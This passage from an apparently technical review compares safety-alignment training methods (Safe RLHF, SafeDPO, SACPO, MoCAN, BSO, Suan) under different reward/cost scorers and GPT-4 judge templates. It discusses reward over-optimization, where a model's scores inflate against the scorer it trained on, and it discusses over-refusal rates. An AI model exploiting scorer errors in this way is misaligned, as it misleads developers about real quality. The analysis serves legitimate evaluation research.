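where R is the average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the new model's own responses. R measures how much more likely the new model is to write its typical answers than the reference model was. If training changes nothing, R is 1 and the possible shortfall is about 1.4ε. R grows at least as fast as the exponential of the KL divergence, so at a divergence of 5 it is at least 148, and the guarantee weakens to a shortfall of 9ε or more. An error of half a point could then hide a loss of more than 4.6 points, while the largest improvement in the MoCAN experiment was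 about 5.2. This is a worst case, and the actual loss may be far smaller. But the guarantee is weakest for the models that training has changed most, and scoring them again with the same scorer cannot reveal the error.

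## Scores from other reward and cost models, and reruns by other groups

A second scorer can reveal errors in the training scorer, as long as the two do not share them. Kim and colleagues graded Safe RLHF and SafeDPO models with both the v1.0 and the unified reward and cost models. Safe RLHF's large lead over SafeDPO in average helpfulness and harmlessness under the v1.0 scorers disappeared under the unified ones.

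### The same models under two pairs of scorers

Kim and colleagues trained Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and three ordinary DPO models from the same fine-tuned model, SFT. DPO-helpful was trained on the helpfulness labels, DPO-harmless on the harmlessness labels, and DPO-SafeBetter on only the helpfulness pairs whose preferred response was safe. They downloaded SACPO and P-SACPO and scored them only with the unified scorers. Each model wrote one response per prompt, and the published counts cover 798 prompts. Harmlessness is the average cost with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The harmless ratio is the share of responses with a cost of zero or less.

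| Model | Helpfulness, v1.0 | Helpfulness, unified | Harmlessness, v1.0 | Harmlessness, unified | Harmless ratio, v1.0 | Harmless ratio, unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.19 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.77 | 45.25% | 45.49% |
| DPO-helpful | 4.85 | 10.00 | −3.53 | −2.23 | 36.00% | 37.59% |
| DPO-harmless | 0.00 | 0.52 | 3.96 | 3.14 | 73.00% | 75.69% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 4.16 | 9.08 | −0.53 | −0.20 | 48.88% | 49.75% |
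| Safe RLHF | 10.00 | 4.23 | 11.82 | 3.63 | 91.25% | 88.97% |
| SafeDPO | 1.35 | 4.61 | 7.65 | 5.97 | 96.00% | 96.87% |
| SACPO | not scored | 2.80 | not scored | 4.34 | not scored | 89.60% |
| P-SACPO | not scored | 3.88 | not scored | 4.16 | not scored | 85.46% |

Changing the reward and cost models reverses the order of Safe RLHF and SafeDPO on helpfulness and average harmlessness, but SafeDPO has the higher share of safe responses under both cost models. Under the v1.0 scorers, Safe RLHF has a much better average cost but about twice as many unsafe responses (8.75% against 4%). This is because it pushes the cost of already safe responses further below zero, which improves the average without changing the share of safe responses.

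Chance in the choice of prompts cannot explain the gap in the ratio. Under the unified cost model, only SafeDPO's answer was safe on 72 prompts, and only Safe RLHF's was safe on 9. Both answers were unsafe on another 16.

### What the helpfulness scores mean

Safe RLHF's helpfulness scores of 10 and 4.23 are on different scales. Reward model scores have no meaningful zero, so Kim and colleagues rescaled each set. For the v1.0 scores, they set the lowest of the six models, DPO-harmless, to 0 and the highest, Safe RLHF, to 10, so the 10 means only that Safe RLHF came first. For the unified scores, where Safe RLHF gets 4.23, they set SFT to 0 and DPO-helpful to 10.

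Subtracting SFT's 0.187 from the v1.0 scores, dividing by the 4.665 points between SFT and DPO-helpful, and multiplying by 10 puts them on the second scale, where SFT is 0 and DPO-helpful is 10. Safe RLHF then scores 21.0 under v1.0, about twice DPO-helpful's improvement over SFT, but only 4.2 under the unified scorer, less than half that improvement. The other models' scores change much less from v1.0 to the unified scorer: SafeDPO goes from 2.5 to 4.6, DPO-SafeBetter from 8.5 to 9.1, and DPO-harmless from −0.4 to 0.5.

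Rescaling also makes SafeDPO's lead in unified helpfulness look larger than it is. The original scores are 1.17 for SafeDPO and 0.95 for Safe RLHF, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a response with a 0.22-point lead wins 55% of comparisons. Elsewhere in the paper, Kim and colleagues give SafeDPO's rescaled score as 4.86 instead of 4.61, and DPO-harmless's as 1.04 instead of 0.52. These differences between evaluations of the same method are about as large as the rescaled gap of 0.38 points between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, so on this evidence the two are roughly tied on helpfulness. However, SafeDPO kept its lead on both average reward and average cost when Kim and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds.

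A score of 10 is also not a good target for a safe model. DPO-helpful scored 10 while giving unsafe answers to 62% of the prompts, and some of its reward probably comes from answering harmful requests in detail.

### Over-optimization

Training makes a model more likely to write responses that its scorer overrates. According to the formula for the optimal model, if the scorer overrates a response by e points, the odds of the model producing it instead of a correctly scored one rise by an extra factor of exp(e/β). At β = 0.1, an error of 0.3 points multiplies the odds by about 20. The score can therefore keep rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimization.

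Kim and colleagues trained their own reward and cost models for their Safe RLHF run, using nearly the same data, architecture and settings as the v1.0 models. The v1.0 models are therefore nearly the same as the models that scored responses during training, and probably share many of their errors.

The harmlessness scores fit this explanation well. Both cost models graded Safe RLHF and five other models. For the other five, a straight line predicts the v1.0 score from the unified score to within about 0.3 points. The same line predicts a v1.0 score of 4.6 for Safe RLHF, but its actual score is 11.8. Safe RLHF is also the only one of the six that was trained against a near-copy of one of the cost models. The disagreement does not by itself show which cost model is wrong, but over-optimization would produce this pattern. When Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, it also preferred SafeDPO.

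Under the unified scorers, Safe RLHF still raised the harmless ratio from 45% to 89% and improved helpfulness over SFT, but the improvement was smaller than the v1.0 scores indicate.

Safe RLHF may not always over-optimize helpfulness this much. In Liu and colleagues' test with the v1.0 scorers, Beaver-v1 had almost the same average cost as Kim and colleagues' Safe RLHF model, but its reward was well below that of a DPO model trained for helpfulness. In Kim and colleagues' run, Safe RLHF's reward was far above that of the equivalent DPO model. The prompts and starting models differ, but the large difference in results suggests that Kim and colleagues' run optimized the reward score much harder than Dai and colleagues' original run did. Both Safe RLHF models had very low costs, so part of Beaver-v1's apparent safety under the v1.0 scorers may also be over-optimization.

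The same doubt applies to Beaver-v3's lead over PD-DPO, because Du and colleagues measured it with the v1.0 scorers. Beaver-v3 trained against newer scorers, but it descends from Beaver-v1 and may have kept some traits that the v1.0 models overrate. Scoring it with the unified models would be an easy test.

### Are the unified scorers independent?

Kim and colleagues describe the unified models as independent evaluators and call the drop in Safe RLHF's scores "direct empirical evidence" of over-optimization. They were more cautious in their May 2025 preprint, where they wrote that the v1.0 evaluation "may be biased" in favour of Safe RLHF.

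The unified reward and cost models are not fully independent of the scorers they are supposed to check. PKU-Alignment, the Peking University team behind Safe RLHF, made both pairs. The card for the unified reward model, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model*, lists PKU-SafeRLHF as the training data and LLaMA and Alpaca as the base. A copy of the v1.0 card, PaddleNLP's *beaver-7b-v1.0-reward*, uses the same sentence to describe its training data. The page for the unified cost model, PKU-Alignment's *beaver-7b-unified-cost*, lists the same dataset. The unified models are outside scorers only in that neither Safe RLHF nor SafeDPO trained against them. They share an architecture, a labelling scheme and some labels with the other pair.

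This overlap makes the fall in Safe RLHF's scores stronger evidence of over-optimization. If both pairs of reward and cost models overrate the same kind of answer, switching pairs does not remove that inflation. The fall reflects only the errors the pairs do not share, so the full over-optimization could be larger.

The unified and v1.0 models may disagree so much about Safe RLHF because only the unified models were trained on the later rounds of labels. Those labels cover responses from the Beaver models, each trained against an earlier scorer, so the unified models could learn to give lower scores to answers that the v1.0 models overrate. They had no labelled responses from SafeDPO, so they may overrate some of its answers and be less accurate about it than about Safe RLHF.

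Scorers built on these labels probably don't favour SafeDPO over Safe RLHF just because SafeDPO trains on the labels directly. Safe RLHF learned from the same labelling scheme through its reward and cost models, so any quirk in the guidelines should help both. The other results don't point to a general advantage for direct training either. SACPO and DPO-harmless also train directly on the labels, but SACPO only matches Safe RLHF's harmless ratio, and DPO-harmless falls 13 points short of it.

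SafeDPO may have a more specific advantage on the harmless ratio. It learns from safe-or-unsafe labels, and the cost model learns to put its zero at the boundary between those labels. The harmless ratio is the share of responses on the safe side of that zero, so SafeDPO's objective is almost the same as the measure, while Safe RLHF limits only the average cost. SafeDPO's objective is better for a user who cares how often a model gives an unsafe answer, and its win on this measure is fair. But the boundary follows PKU-Alignment's guidelines, and a cost model trained on another laboratory's labels might place it elsewhere.

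### SACPO, simpler controls and tuning

Only SafeDPO clearly beats Safe RLHF in these results. SACPO gave 715 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 710, a negligible difference, but SACPO's original reward score was 0.13, compared with 0.95 for Safe RLHF. P-SACPO gave 682 safe answers and had a reward score of 0.75, both worse than Safe RLHF's, although its average cost was slightly better. The SACPO models' different starting point may also have affected these results.

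The DPO controls help explain where SafeDPO's safety comes from. DPO-SafeBetter, which removes pairs with an unsafe winner, raised the harmless ratio only to about 50%. Kim and colleagues then added SafeDPO's margin to each DPO variant. At a margin of 10, the harmless ratio was 52% for DPO-helpful, 62% for DPO-SafeBetter and 94% for DPO-harmless. DPO-harmless scored 3.43 for helpfulness and 5.58 for harmlessness, making it safer than Safe RLHF and a little less helpful, without SafeDPO's reordering of the helpfulness pairs. Kim and colleagues present these results as evidence that the margin alone is not enough, which is true for the two variants trained on helpfulness labels. But the results also suggest that any DPO model can get much of the safety gain if it regularly learns to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones by a wide margin.

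Kim and colleagues tuned SafeDPO more than Safe RLHF. They tried SafeDPO with margins of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 and used 10 in the main comparison. For Safe RLHF, they used the original settings but reduced the batch size to 8 to avoid running out of memory. A small batch makes PPO's updates noisier. A stricter cost limit might also have led Safe RLHF to give fewer unsafe answers. The difference in tuning does not fully explain SafeDPO's results, because SafeDPO with no margin was already about as safe and helpful as Safe RLHF.

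They also trained SafeDPO on models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters with the same settings and measured harmless ratios of 95.5% to 97.9%. That experiment had no online baseline, so it shows that SafeDPO works across these sizes but not whether it keeps its lead over Safe RLHF.

The final paper describes SafeDPO as discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe, but the preprint describes it as keeping them in their original order. Both versions report the same scores, so it is unclear which rule produced them and which one a rerun should use. The difference could matter because a model trained on these pairs learns to prefer the more helpful of two unsafe answers.

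### MoCAN and PeCAN in a second laboratory

Kim and colleagues also retrained MoCAN and PeCAN with Huang and colleagues' public code, on Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, at several of the original values of λ. They graded the retrained models with the unified scorers. Safe RLHF was not part of this experiment, but under the same scorers it scored 4.23 for helpfulness and had a harmless ratio of 88.97%.

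| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAN, λ = 0.1 | 5.97 | −1.64 | 40.50% |
| MoCAN, λ = 0.5 | 6.51 | −1.59 | 40.13% |
| MoCAN, λ = 0.9 | 6.02 | −0.91 | 45.13% |
| MoCAN, λ = 2.0 | 5.97 | −0.24 | 49.75% |
| PeCAN, λ = 0.15 | 5.35 | −0.38 | 48.38% |
| PeCAN, λ = 1.0 | 0.85 | 3.94 | 87.88% |
| PeCAN, λ = 3.2 | 0.61 | 4.33 | 90.63% |

In the rerun, MoCAN was more helpful than Safe RLHF but barely safer than an ordinary fine-tuned model, even at λ = 2. Huang and colleagues had found that raising λ from 0.1 to 2 improved their MoCAN models' safety by about 6.4 points under the v1.0 cost model. The same increase in the rerun improved safety by only 1.4 points, or about 1.9 after adjusting for the different scales of the two cost models.

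Over-optimization could explain the gap, because the v1.0 scorers supplied MoCAN's training labels and the improvement may not show up under the unified scorers. But Safe RLHF also trained against close relatives of the v1.0 scorers, and it kept a much larger share of its gain. The rerun may instead have failed to reproduce the original models. That seems at least as likely, since Huang and colleagues also found clear safety gains with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. If the v1.0 scorers gave the retrained models high scores, that would point to over-optimization, while low scores would point to a failed reproduction, but Kim and colleagues did not publish those scores.

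In the rerun, PeCAN's harmless ratio rose from 48% to 91% as its helpfulness fell from 5.35 to 0.61. At λ = 3.2 it was about as safe as Safe RLHF but hardly more helpful than SFT. Nearly all of the change came between λ = 0.15 and λ = 1, where Kim and colleagues trained no models. A λ in that gap could give a good compromise between safety and helpfulness, but the model would have to be far better than linear interpolation between the two neighbouring models suggests. At Safe RLHF's level of helpfulness, interpolation gives a harmless ratio of only 58%.

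### BSO

By 2026, newer offline methods were using SafeDPO as a baseline. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared their method, Bregman Safety Optimization, with Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO, all trained from the same starting models. Like SafeDPO, BSO starts from the model that is optimal when each unsafe response is penalized. It then derives a family of losses that this model minimizes, including SafeDPO's loss.

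The methods in this family weight each pair differently during training. Let m be the amount by which the model already separates the two responses in the right direction, minus any safety margin, and let R = exp(−m). SafeDPO gives the pair a weight of R / (1 + R), which never exceeds 1. BSO's main version uses (R^(1+a) + R^(−a)) / 4, where a is a setting. Both weights are one half when m is zero. When m is −3, SafeDPO's weight is 0.95 and BSO's, at a = 0.2, is about 9. BSO therefore concentrates on pairs in which the model has not yet separated a safe response from an unsafe one.

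Nguyen and colleagues used a margin of 30. Taken literally, the formula then gives such a pair a starting weight of about 10¹⁵, compared with one half for a pair of two safe responses. Their training also caps the size of each update, and that cap must be a large part of what keeps training stable. The balance of weights described in their theory is probably not what produces the results.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and graded one response per test prompt with the unified scorers. For both models, BSO scored highest on both helpfulness and the harmless ratio. Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO were all safer than the starting model but somewhat less helpful. The paper plots these results without giving the numbers, so the gaps between Safe RLHF and the offline baselines cannot be compared with those in Kim and colleagues' paper. In a separate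 test with DeepSeek-V4 as the judge, Nguyen and colleagues describe SafeDPO as relatively strong on safety and Safe RLHF and SACPO as intermediate, which broadly matches Kim and colleagues' ranking.

Part of BSO's lead comes from tuning. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight margins and six values of a on the 0.5B model, and apparently chose the best using the same test scores they report. At the best margin, BSO was only slightly safer than SafeDPO, and at a = 0.6 or above both of its scores collapsed. They list settings for BSO but not for the baselines, and they don't say which reward and cost models they used to train Safe RLHF. If they used the unified models, the evaluation would have favoured Safe RLHF, and BSO's win would be more impressive.

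### Suan

SafeDPO does much worse in *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026), which compares the method of that name with DPO, SafeDPO and IPO, a DPO variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses. The comparison had no online baseline, so the results are evidence about SafeDPO's reliability but not about whether it beats Safe RLHF. Cherednichenko and Klypa measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, how a small language-model judge rated answers to ordinary tasks, and how often the models refused harmless requests. They used no reward or cost models.

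Suan's loss has two parts. The first is −log σ(log π(y_s|x) − log π(y_h|x) + τ), where y_s is the preferred response and y_h the rejected one. When τ is above zero, a pair soon loses influence once the model prefers y_s. The second part pulls the probabilities of both responses back towards their values under the reference model. DPO lacks this part and controls only the gap between the responses, so it can lower the probability of both. On Gemma-2, Cherednichenko and Klypa found that DPO and SafeDPO markedly reduced the probabilities of the preferred responses, while Suan kept them closer to the reference model's.

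They trained eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The table averages their results over the eight models. For the first two measures, it also averages over four sets of harmful requests and three sets of ordinary tasks.

| Method | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Helpfulness, 1–5 | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.8% | 4.05 | 4.2% | 1.9% |
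| DPO | 6.1% | 3.69 | 25.3% | 31.7% |
| IPO | 26.1% | 3.98 | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 2.70 | 17.7% | 20.6% |
| Suan | 11.7% | 4.16 | 7.4% | 4.0% |

SafeDPO was again the safest method, but it was much less helpful than the model it started from. Some of its measured safety probably comes from poor writing, since a model that writes poor text also writes poor instructions for causing harm. Cherednichenko and Klypa set aside some of the safety scores for this reason. The damage varied widely between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, SafeDPO cut Gemma-2's accuracy from 64% to 33% but Qwen-3's only from 70% to 69%.

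Kim and colleagues measured helpfulness only on prompts from the safety dataset, so they could have missed a loss of this kind. But the training settings may also have caused the loss. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan and write that they used the published default settings for the baselines. However, they describe only one training schedule, a single pass through the data at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, with quantized models and LoRA. Kim and colleagues used three passes at 10⁻⁶. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate, so the 200-fold difference is less extreme than it looks, but a margin chosen for Kim and colleagues' schedule may be too large for this one. Cherednichenko and Klypa did vary β for SafeDPO on Llama-3.1, and Suan stayed ahead on helpfulness and needless refusals at every value. They report no similar search over SafeDPO's margin or learning rate.

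## Verdicts of language-model judges

The reward and cost models used so far were all trained on PKU-Alignment's labels. A general-purpose language model such as GPT-4 was not, so it can serve as a more independent judge. It receives a prompt, one or two answers, and grading instructions, called a template, and returns scores. However, these scores depend on the model's own standards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and small changes to the template can change the result.

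Dai and colleagues wrote the templates that the later studies adapted. The helpfulness template lists nine qualities, including accuracy, completeness and politeness, and the harmlessness template lists the 14 harm categories. With these templates, GPT-4 rated Beaver-v3 245 Elo points above Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 268 points above it on harmlessness. Elo ratings summarize pairwise comparisons, and these leads correspond to winning about 80% and 82% of them. The offline studies used similar comparisons to test whether their methods improve Alpaca-7B more than Safe RLHF does.

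### SACPO against Beaver-v1

Wachi and colleagues tested helpfulness on 129 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a public test of instruction following, and harmlessness on 83 prompts that Dai and colleagues had written to provoke unsafe answers. They used separate sets because, in early tests on harmful prompts, GPT-4 rated some cautious models as more helpful than the researchers thought they were.

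GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the reproduced Alpaca-7B, the starting model. A win rate of 50% means GPT-4 judged the two equally good. The table gives the results for SACPO with the helpfulness step first and β = 0.1. The P-SACPO percentages are the weights of the cautious λ = 10 model in the average.

| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v1 | 59.6% | 69.2% |
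| DPO, helpfulness only | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| SACPO, λ = 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO, λ = 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO, λ = 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO, λ = 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| P-SACPO, 25% | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| P-SACPO, 50% | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| P-SACPO, 75% | 76.4% | 76.8% |

SACPO is both more helpful and more harmless than Beaver-v1 at λ = 4 and λ = 10, and at λ = 2 it is more helpful and about equally harmless. Raising λ from 1 to 4 increases harmlessness by 23 points and lowers helpfulness by about 5. Raising it to 10 lowers helpfulness by another 6 points without increasing harmlessness.

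These leads are less certain than they look. Wachi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade every response three times and found standard deviations of about one point for most models. These deviations measure how consistently GPT-4 grades the same answers, not how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. The 11-point lead in harmlessness at λ = 4 amounts to about nine of the 83 prompts. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be up to 7 points. It is probably smaller, since both models answered the same prompts, but a different set of 83 could still give a noticeably different gap. The strongest single result is P-SACPO's 17-point lead in helpfulness at 75%, nearly three standard errors by the same calculation.

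The harmlessness-only model had one ordinary DPO run on the harmlessness labels, with no helpfulness step, yet it matched Beaver-v1 on helpfulness and beat it by 12 points on harmlessness. Beating Beaver-v1 in this test is therefore weak evidence for stepwise training in particular. SACPO's contribution is clearer when it is compared with the harmlessness-only model. At λ = 4, SACPO is about as harmless, and its helpfulness win rate is 8 points higher.

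All the numerical results for Safe RLHF are for Beaver-v1. Wachi and colleagues also plotted Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 but did not tabulate win rates for them, so the size of any gap to those later models is unclear.

### Order, loss and merging

In theory, SACPO should reach the same model whichever step comes first. Wachi and colleagues report broadly comparable results for the two orders, with some unexplained gaps, especially at the lowest setting. These gaps may be partly because most of the models they compared were not trained toward the same optimum.

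When helpfulness came first, its DPO coefficient was 0.1, and the harmlessness coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.1. When harmlessness came first, its coefficient was 0.01, and the helpfulness coefficient varied. The optimum depends on both coefficients, so the two series share a target only at 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. With those settings, the helpfulness-first model (λ = 10 in the table) had win rates of 62.7% and 79.3%, and the harmlessness-first model had 67.2% and 80.7%. (The published table labels the harmlessness-first row 0.05, but it already has a row for 0.05, and the list of settings implies 0.1.) These differences are well within sampling error, so this pair supports the theory.

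The worst harmlessness-first model used a coefficient of 0.01 in both steps. Its helpfulness win rate was 42.8%, below the starting model's, even though its last training step was for helpfulness. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the network could not represent the optimum or that DPO failed to find it. Either explanation is plausible, because such a small coefficient lets the model move very far from the reference model.

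The choice of loss mattered more than the order. Wachi and colleagues also tried Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual responses marked good or bad rather than pairs. KTO for helpfulness followed by DPO for harmlessness worked well, with win rates of 72.5% and 78.9% at λ = 4. With DPO for helpfulness and KTO for harmlessness, the harmlessness win rate never exceeded 53%. Not every mixture of losses works, then, although the ability to mix them is one of SACPO's advertised advantages.

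P-SACPO achieves the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in the study. The 75% mixture gains 28 of the 30 points of harmlessness that separate the two models it averages, and loses only 3 of the 16 points of helpfulness. If win rates changed in proportion to the weights, the mixture would score about 67% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness, instead of 76.4% and 76.8%. It also beats the directly trained models at λ = 1 and λ = 2 on both measures. Averaging separately trained helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models gave a worse compromise, with the most cautious mixture scoring 69.4% and 69.0%. The benefit therefore seems to depend on training one of the averaged models from the other, although no theory yet explains this.

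### MoCAN and PeCAN

Huang and colleagues used the same two sources of prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and Beaver-v1 as the online baseline. They compared eight MoCAN models and four PeCAN models with Alpaca-7B. MoCAN had the highest safety win rate at any given level of helpfulness, ahead of Beaver-v1 and the DPO models. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN.

This is evidence of MoCAN's gains from a grader that did not supply MoCAN's training labels. But Huang and colleagues show the win rates only as points on a plot, without error bars. The small number of safety prompts again makes each win rate uncertain.

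Their safety template also seems to contain a copying error. In it, they tell GPT-4 Turbo to evaluate "the helpfulness and quality" of the answers, then to give higher scores for more harmless information, and they list the categories of harm. A judge following these instructions could give some credit for helpfulness in what is supposed to be a safety score. It is unknown how much this affected the ranking.

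### One comparison under three templates

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the template directly. GPT-4 compared Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and the ordinary DPO models with their shared starting model, SFT, on the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test prompts. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4 graded them with three templates:

- The single-answer template shows GPT-4 one answer at a time and asks for a short explanation and then a score. The answer with the higher score wins.
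- The explain-first template, from Dai and colleagues, shows both answers and asks for a comparison before the scores.
- The score-first template, from Huang and colleagues, shows both answers and asks for the scores before the explanation.

| Template | Measure | Safe RLHF's win rate over SFT | SafeDPO's win rate over SFT | SafeDPO's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | Harmlessness | 46.0% | 48.8% | 2.8 |
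| Explain-first | Harmlessness | 84.9% | 90.0% | 5.1 |
| Score-first | Harmlessness | 68.8% | 87.5% | 18.8 |
| Single-answer | Helpfulness | 77.7% | 84.1% | 6.3 |
| Explain-first | Helpfulness | 85.5% | 91.6% | 6.1 |
| Score-first | Helpfulness | 67.5% | 91.6% | 24.1 |

SafeDPO leads in all six comparisons, but the size of its lead depends on the template. The single-answer results suggest that the two methods are close on harmlessness, while the score-first results suggest a large advantage for SafeDPO.

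The lead under the single-answer template is small partly because GPT-4 already rated SFT's answer safe on 53% of the prompts. When both answers are clearly safe, both tend to get top scores. Nearly half of the harmlessness comparisons ended in a tie, so no method could win much more than half of them. The paired templates show GPT-4 both answers side by side, so it can rate one safe answer above another and declares far fewer ties.

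SafeDPO's leads over Safe RLHF are large under the score-first template almost entirely because Safe RLHF did worse there. SafeDPO's helpfulness win rate was 91.6% under both the explain-first and score-first templates, while Safe RLHF's was 18 points lower under score-first and those of the three DPO models were 7 to 12 points lower. Counting ties as half a win reduces SafeDPO's score-first leads to about 14 points on harmlessness and 20 on helpfulness, still much larger than under the other templates.

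For helpfulness, these two templates have almost the same wording. They differ mainly in whether GPT-4 writes its explanation before or after the scores, so this order is the most likely cause of the change. A language model generates text in order, so an explanation written after the scores cannot influence them. For harmlessness, the mistaken request to judge "helpfulness and quality" may also contribute.

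One of Kim and colleagues' examples suggests that the score-first template produces less consistent grades. A user writes that they want to punch a sloppy colleague. Safe RLHF's answer tells the user not to, and to explain the problem to the colleague and ask for better work. SafeDPO's answer similarly says that violence is not appropriate and that the user should talk to the colleague calmly or go to a supervisor. PeCAN's answer also recommends talking to the colleague. Under the single-answer template, GPT-4 gave Safe RLHF 10 for helpfulness, SafeDPO 9 and PeCAN 9. Under the score-first template, it gave them 1, 9 and 1. GPT-4 seems to have switched between judging whether an answer did what the user asked, which would explain the 1s, and judging whether it gave good advice, which would explain the 9.

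This matters for the earlier studies because Wachi and colleagues also asked the judge for scores first, changing Dai and colleagues' template to get what they considered more reliable evaluations. SACPO, MoCAN and PeCAN were therefore all compared with Beaver-v1 under the format that made Safe RLHF look weakest in Kim and colleagues' test. The effect may be smaller on Wachi and colleagues' ordinary helpfulness prompts, where the two meanings of helpfulness rarely conflict. It could be substantial on their harmlessness prompts, but the format might have lowered SACPO's results too, so the comparison can't be corrected simply.

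### Why unsafe answers score as unhelpful

GPT-4's helpfulness scores for Kim and colleagues' models are hard to distinguish from its harmlessness scores. The table gives the average scores under the single-answer template and the share of answers that GPT-4 scored above 5 for harmlessness.

| Model | Helpfulness, 1–10 | Harmlessness, 0–10 | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.25 | 5.61 | 53.0% |
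| DPO-helpful | 4.32 | 4.71 | 43.4% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 5.43 | 6.17 | 58.7% |
| DPO-harmless | 6.69 | 8.42 | 83.8% |
| SACPO | 7.59 | 9.49 | 96.1% |
| P-SACPO | 7.69 | 9.34 | 94.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 7.68 | 9.57 | 96.6% |
| SafeDPO | 8.14 | 9.92 | 100% |

Across the eight models, the correlation between GPT-4's helpfulness and harmlessness scores is 0.99. When the unified reward and cost models do the scoring, the correlation is about −0.4. DPO-helpful shows the difference most clearly, with the highest helpfulness score from the unified reward model and nearly the lowest from GPT-4. On these prompts, a high helpfulness score from GPT-4 mostly means that the model avoided harm.

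The template partly encourages this, because its criteria include accurate information, an understanding of the context, and professional language, and a harmful answer can fail on any of them. In one example, a user asks why Asian people are smarter than others. DPO-helpful's answer offers reasons, while SafeDPO's rejects the stereotype. With the explain-first template, GPT-5.1 gave SafeDPO 8 for helpfulness and DPO-helpful 2, mainly because DPO-helpful's answer accepted a false premise, which is a fair criticism of its accuracy as well as its safety.

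Accuracy does not explain every case. When a user asked for the best scams for taking people's money, DPO-helpful described eight common ones, and GPT-4 gave it 1 or 2 for helpfulness, depending on the template. SafeDPO suggested a side job or selling things online and scored 8 to 10. The list of scams is closer to what the user asked for, so GPT-4 seems to have judged which answer was better for the user or for society. Its developers trained it to refuse such requests, which probably also affects how it grades other models' answers.

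The template affects scores most when the harm is mild. DPO-helpful's advice on insulting a "frenemy" without being noticed scored 4 for helpfulness under the single-answer template, 7 under explain-first and 2 under score-first. SafeDPO's suggestion to set boundaries politely scored 8 under all three.

The constrained objective treats helpfulness and harm as separate quantities to trade off against each other, although a developer might well want helpfulness to include safety, since nobody should get credit for explaining a scam well. If the judge's helpfulness score already includes harm, a safer model gets credit for the same improvement twice, and the score no longer shows how much useful content the model gave up to become safe. Wachi and colleagues' use of ordinary requests avoids most of this problem, because few of those requests have a harmful answer.

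### GPT-5.1's direct comparisons

Win rates over SFT compare two methods only indirectly. At a reviewer's suggestion, Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 compare SafeDPO directly with each of the other models, using the explain-first template. They repeated the helpfulness comparison on only the prompts where both answers were safe, to separate helpfulness from safety. Each cell gives SafeDPO's wins and losses, and the rest are ties.

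| SafeDPO against | Harmlessness | Helpfulness, all pairs | Helpfulness, both answers safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 57.9% / 36.4% | 65.9% / 34.1% | 59.7% / 40.3% |
| P-SACPO | 72.0% / 21.5% | 70.8% / 29.3% | 68.2% / 31.8% |
| SACPO | 74.8% / 19.5% | 76.0% / 23.6% | 73.9% / 25.7% |
| DPO-helpful | 87.3% / 9.0% | 84.5% / 15.4% | 62.1% / 37.5% |

SafeDPO leads Safe RLHF by 22 points on harmlessness and 32 on helpfulness. With about 800 prompts, both leads are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. SafeDPO also clearly beat DPO-harmless and DPO-SafeBetter in Kim and colleagues' comparisons, though the published helpfulness percentages for DPO-harmless add up to 109%.

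Removing the unsafe answers cuts SafeDPO's lead over Safe RLHF on helpfulness from 32 points to 19, so safety accounted for a good part of the original lead. The effect is even larger for DPO-helpful, whose lead falls from 69 points to 25. Kim and colleagues conclude that the remaining lead reflects real improvements in helpfulness, but excluding unsafe answers removes only some of the influence of safety.

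The restriction sorts answers only into safe and unsafe, so the judge can still prefer the more cautious of two safe answers. Most of the remaining prompts are still sensitive or harmful requests, to which a safe answer is usually a refusal or a change of direction. The judge is then mainly comparing how well two models decline, which is not evidence of how well they explain a recipe or fix a program. The restriction also leaves a different set of prompts for each opponent. It removes many of the most dangerous requests against DPO-helpful, which often gives unsafe answers, but keeps nearly all of them against Safe RLHF. The last column therefore cannot be used to rank the other models against each other.

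A better test would use ordinary requests, as Wachi and colleagues did. No one has used a language-model judge to compare SafeDPO's helpfulness with that of Kim and colleagues' Safe RLHF model on such requests.

### Does SACPO beat Safe RLHF?

SafeDPO beat SACPO by much more than it beat Safe RLHF, which suggests that Safe RLHF is better than SACPO. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how often Safe RLHF would win. Excluding ties, SafeDPO's odds of winning on helpfulness are 1.9 to 1 when compared with Safe RLHF and 3.2 to 1 when compared with SACPO. Dividing 3.2 by 1.9 puts Safe RLHF's odds of beating SACPO at 1.7 to 1, or a 62% chance. The same calculation for harmlessness gives 71%. However, Wachi and colleagues found that SACPO did better than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

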